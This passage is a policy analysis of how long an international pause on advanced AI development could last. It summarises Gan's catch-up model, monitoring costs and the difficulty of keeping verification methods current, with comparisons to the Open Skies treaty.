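*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long an AI agreement might last. In the model, two countries agree to pause the development of advanced AI when one is six months ahead. Both countries' stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so the longer it has lasted, the faster the follower would catch up if it secretly broke the agreement.

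Leaving out a small adjustment for the follower's own improving AI, its progress in a month is:

own research × 2^(*t*/12) + 0.106 × gap

Here *t* is the number of months since the pause began, and the gap is the follower's distance behind the leader. The first term doubles every year because computing power doubles every six months in the model, and it takes four times the computing power to double the speed of research. The second term is what the follower learns from the leader, and it shrinks as the gap closes.

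In Gan's example, 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start of the pause comes from what it learns from the leader. It has less to learn as it gets closer, so it would need 12 months to close a six-month gap. By month 24 its own research would be four times as fast, and it could close the same gap in 5.74 months. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, so it would need closer monitoring, which costs more. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

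| Change to the example | How long both countries gain from the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matching safety research and can verify it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Gan presents these figures as an illustration, and they depend on his assumptions about how much each country values the agreement, how fast the follower learns and how long a lead the leader would need to win. The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. In his figures, halving the cost of monitoring adds almost 13 months to the agreement. If the direction is right, cheaper monitoring is valuable, which supports Panda and McKeon's advice to begin the technical work early. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, longer than any case in the table.

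His monitoring cost covers resources such as staff and equipment but not the secrets that inspections reveal, which Daley considers the main difficulty. Gan's equation can roughly show how much these leaks matter. If they doubled the rate at which the follower learned from the leader, the initial catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about 9. With everything else unchanged, the agreement would stop being worthwhile after about 11 months instead of 18.9.

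The comparison with Open Skies is weakest on how long a method stays useful. Tanks were about the same size in 1989 as in 1955, so the same camera could be used to identify both. Early work on aerial photography therefore kept most of its value, even when nobody updated it for decades. AI verification methods, by contrast, may go out of date in months. Fujimoto and Benz warn that the technology may have changed by the time negotiators finish, and suggest starting with confidence-building measures instead. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow about fiftyfold in the 34 months that the Treaty on Open Skies took.

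As training becomes more efficient, a company could also stay within the agreed limit on computing power and still build a model that the limit was meant to prevent. Companies can also make a finished model more capable without training it again, by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Slow outside connections would not stop this, because they are meant to let chips answer questions while preventing them from training. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart concentrated on the first and largest stage of training, but they expected that governments might later have to limit other stages.

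Some preparation should remain useful as the technology changes. Inspectors will need a legal right to enter data centres whatever the chips inside can do, and a register of chips will be useful as long as AI depends on them. Officials who have carried out an inspection together can adapt the routine to new equipment. But the numerical limits and the devices will need frequent replacement, and the Open Skies parties, who had to decide by consensus, were slow to make such changes.
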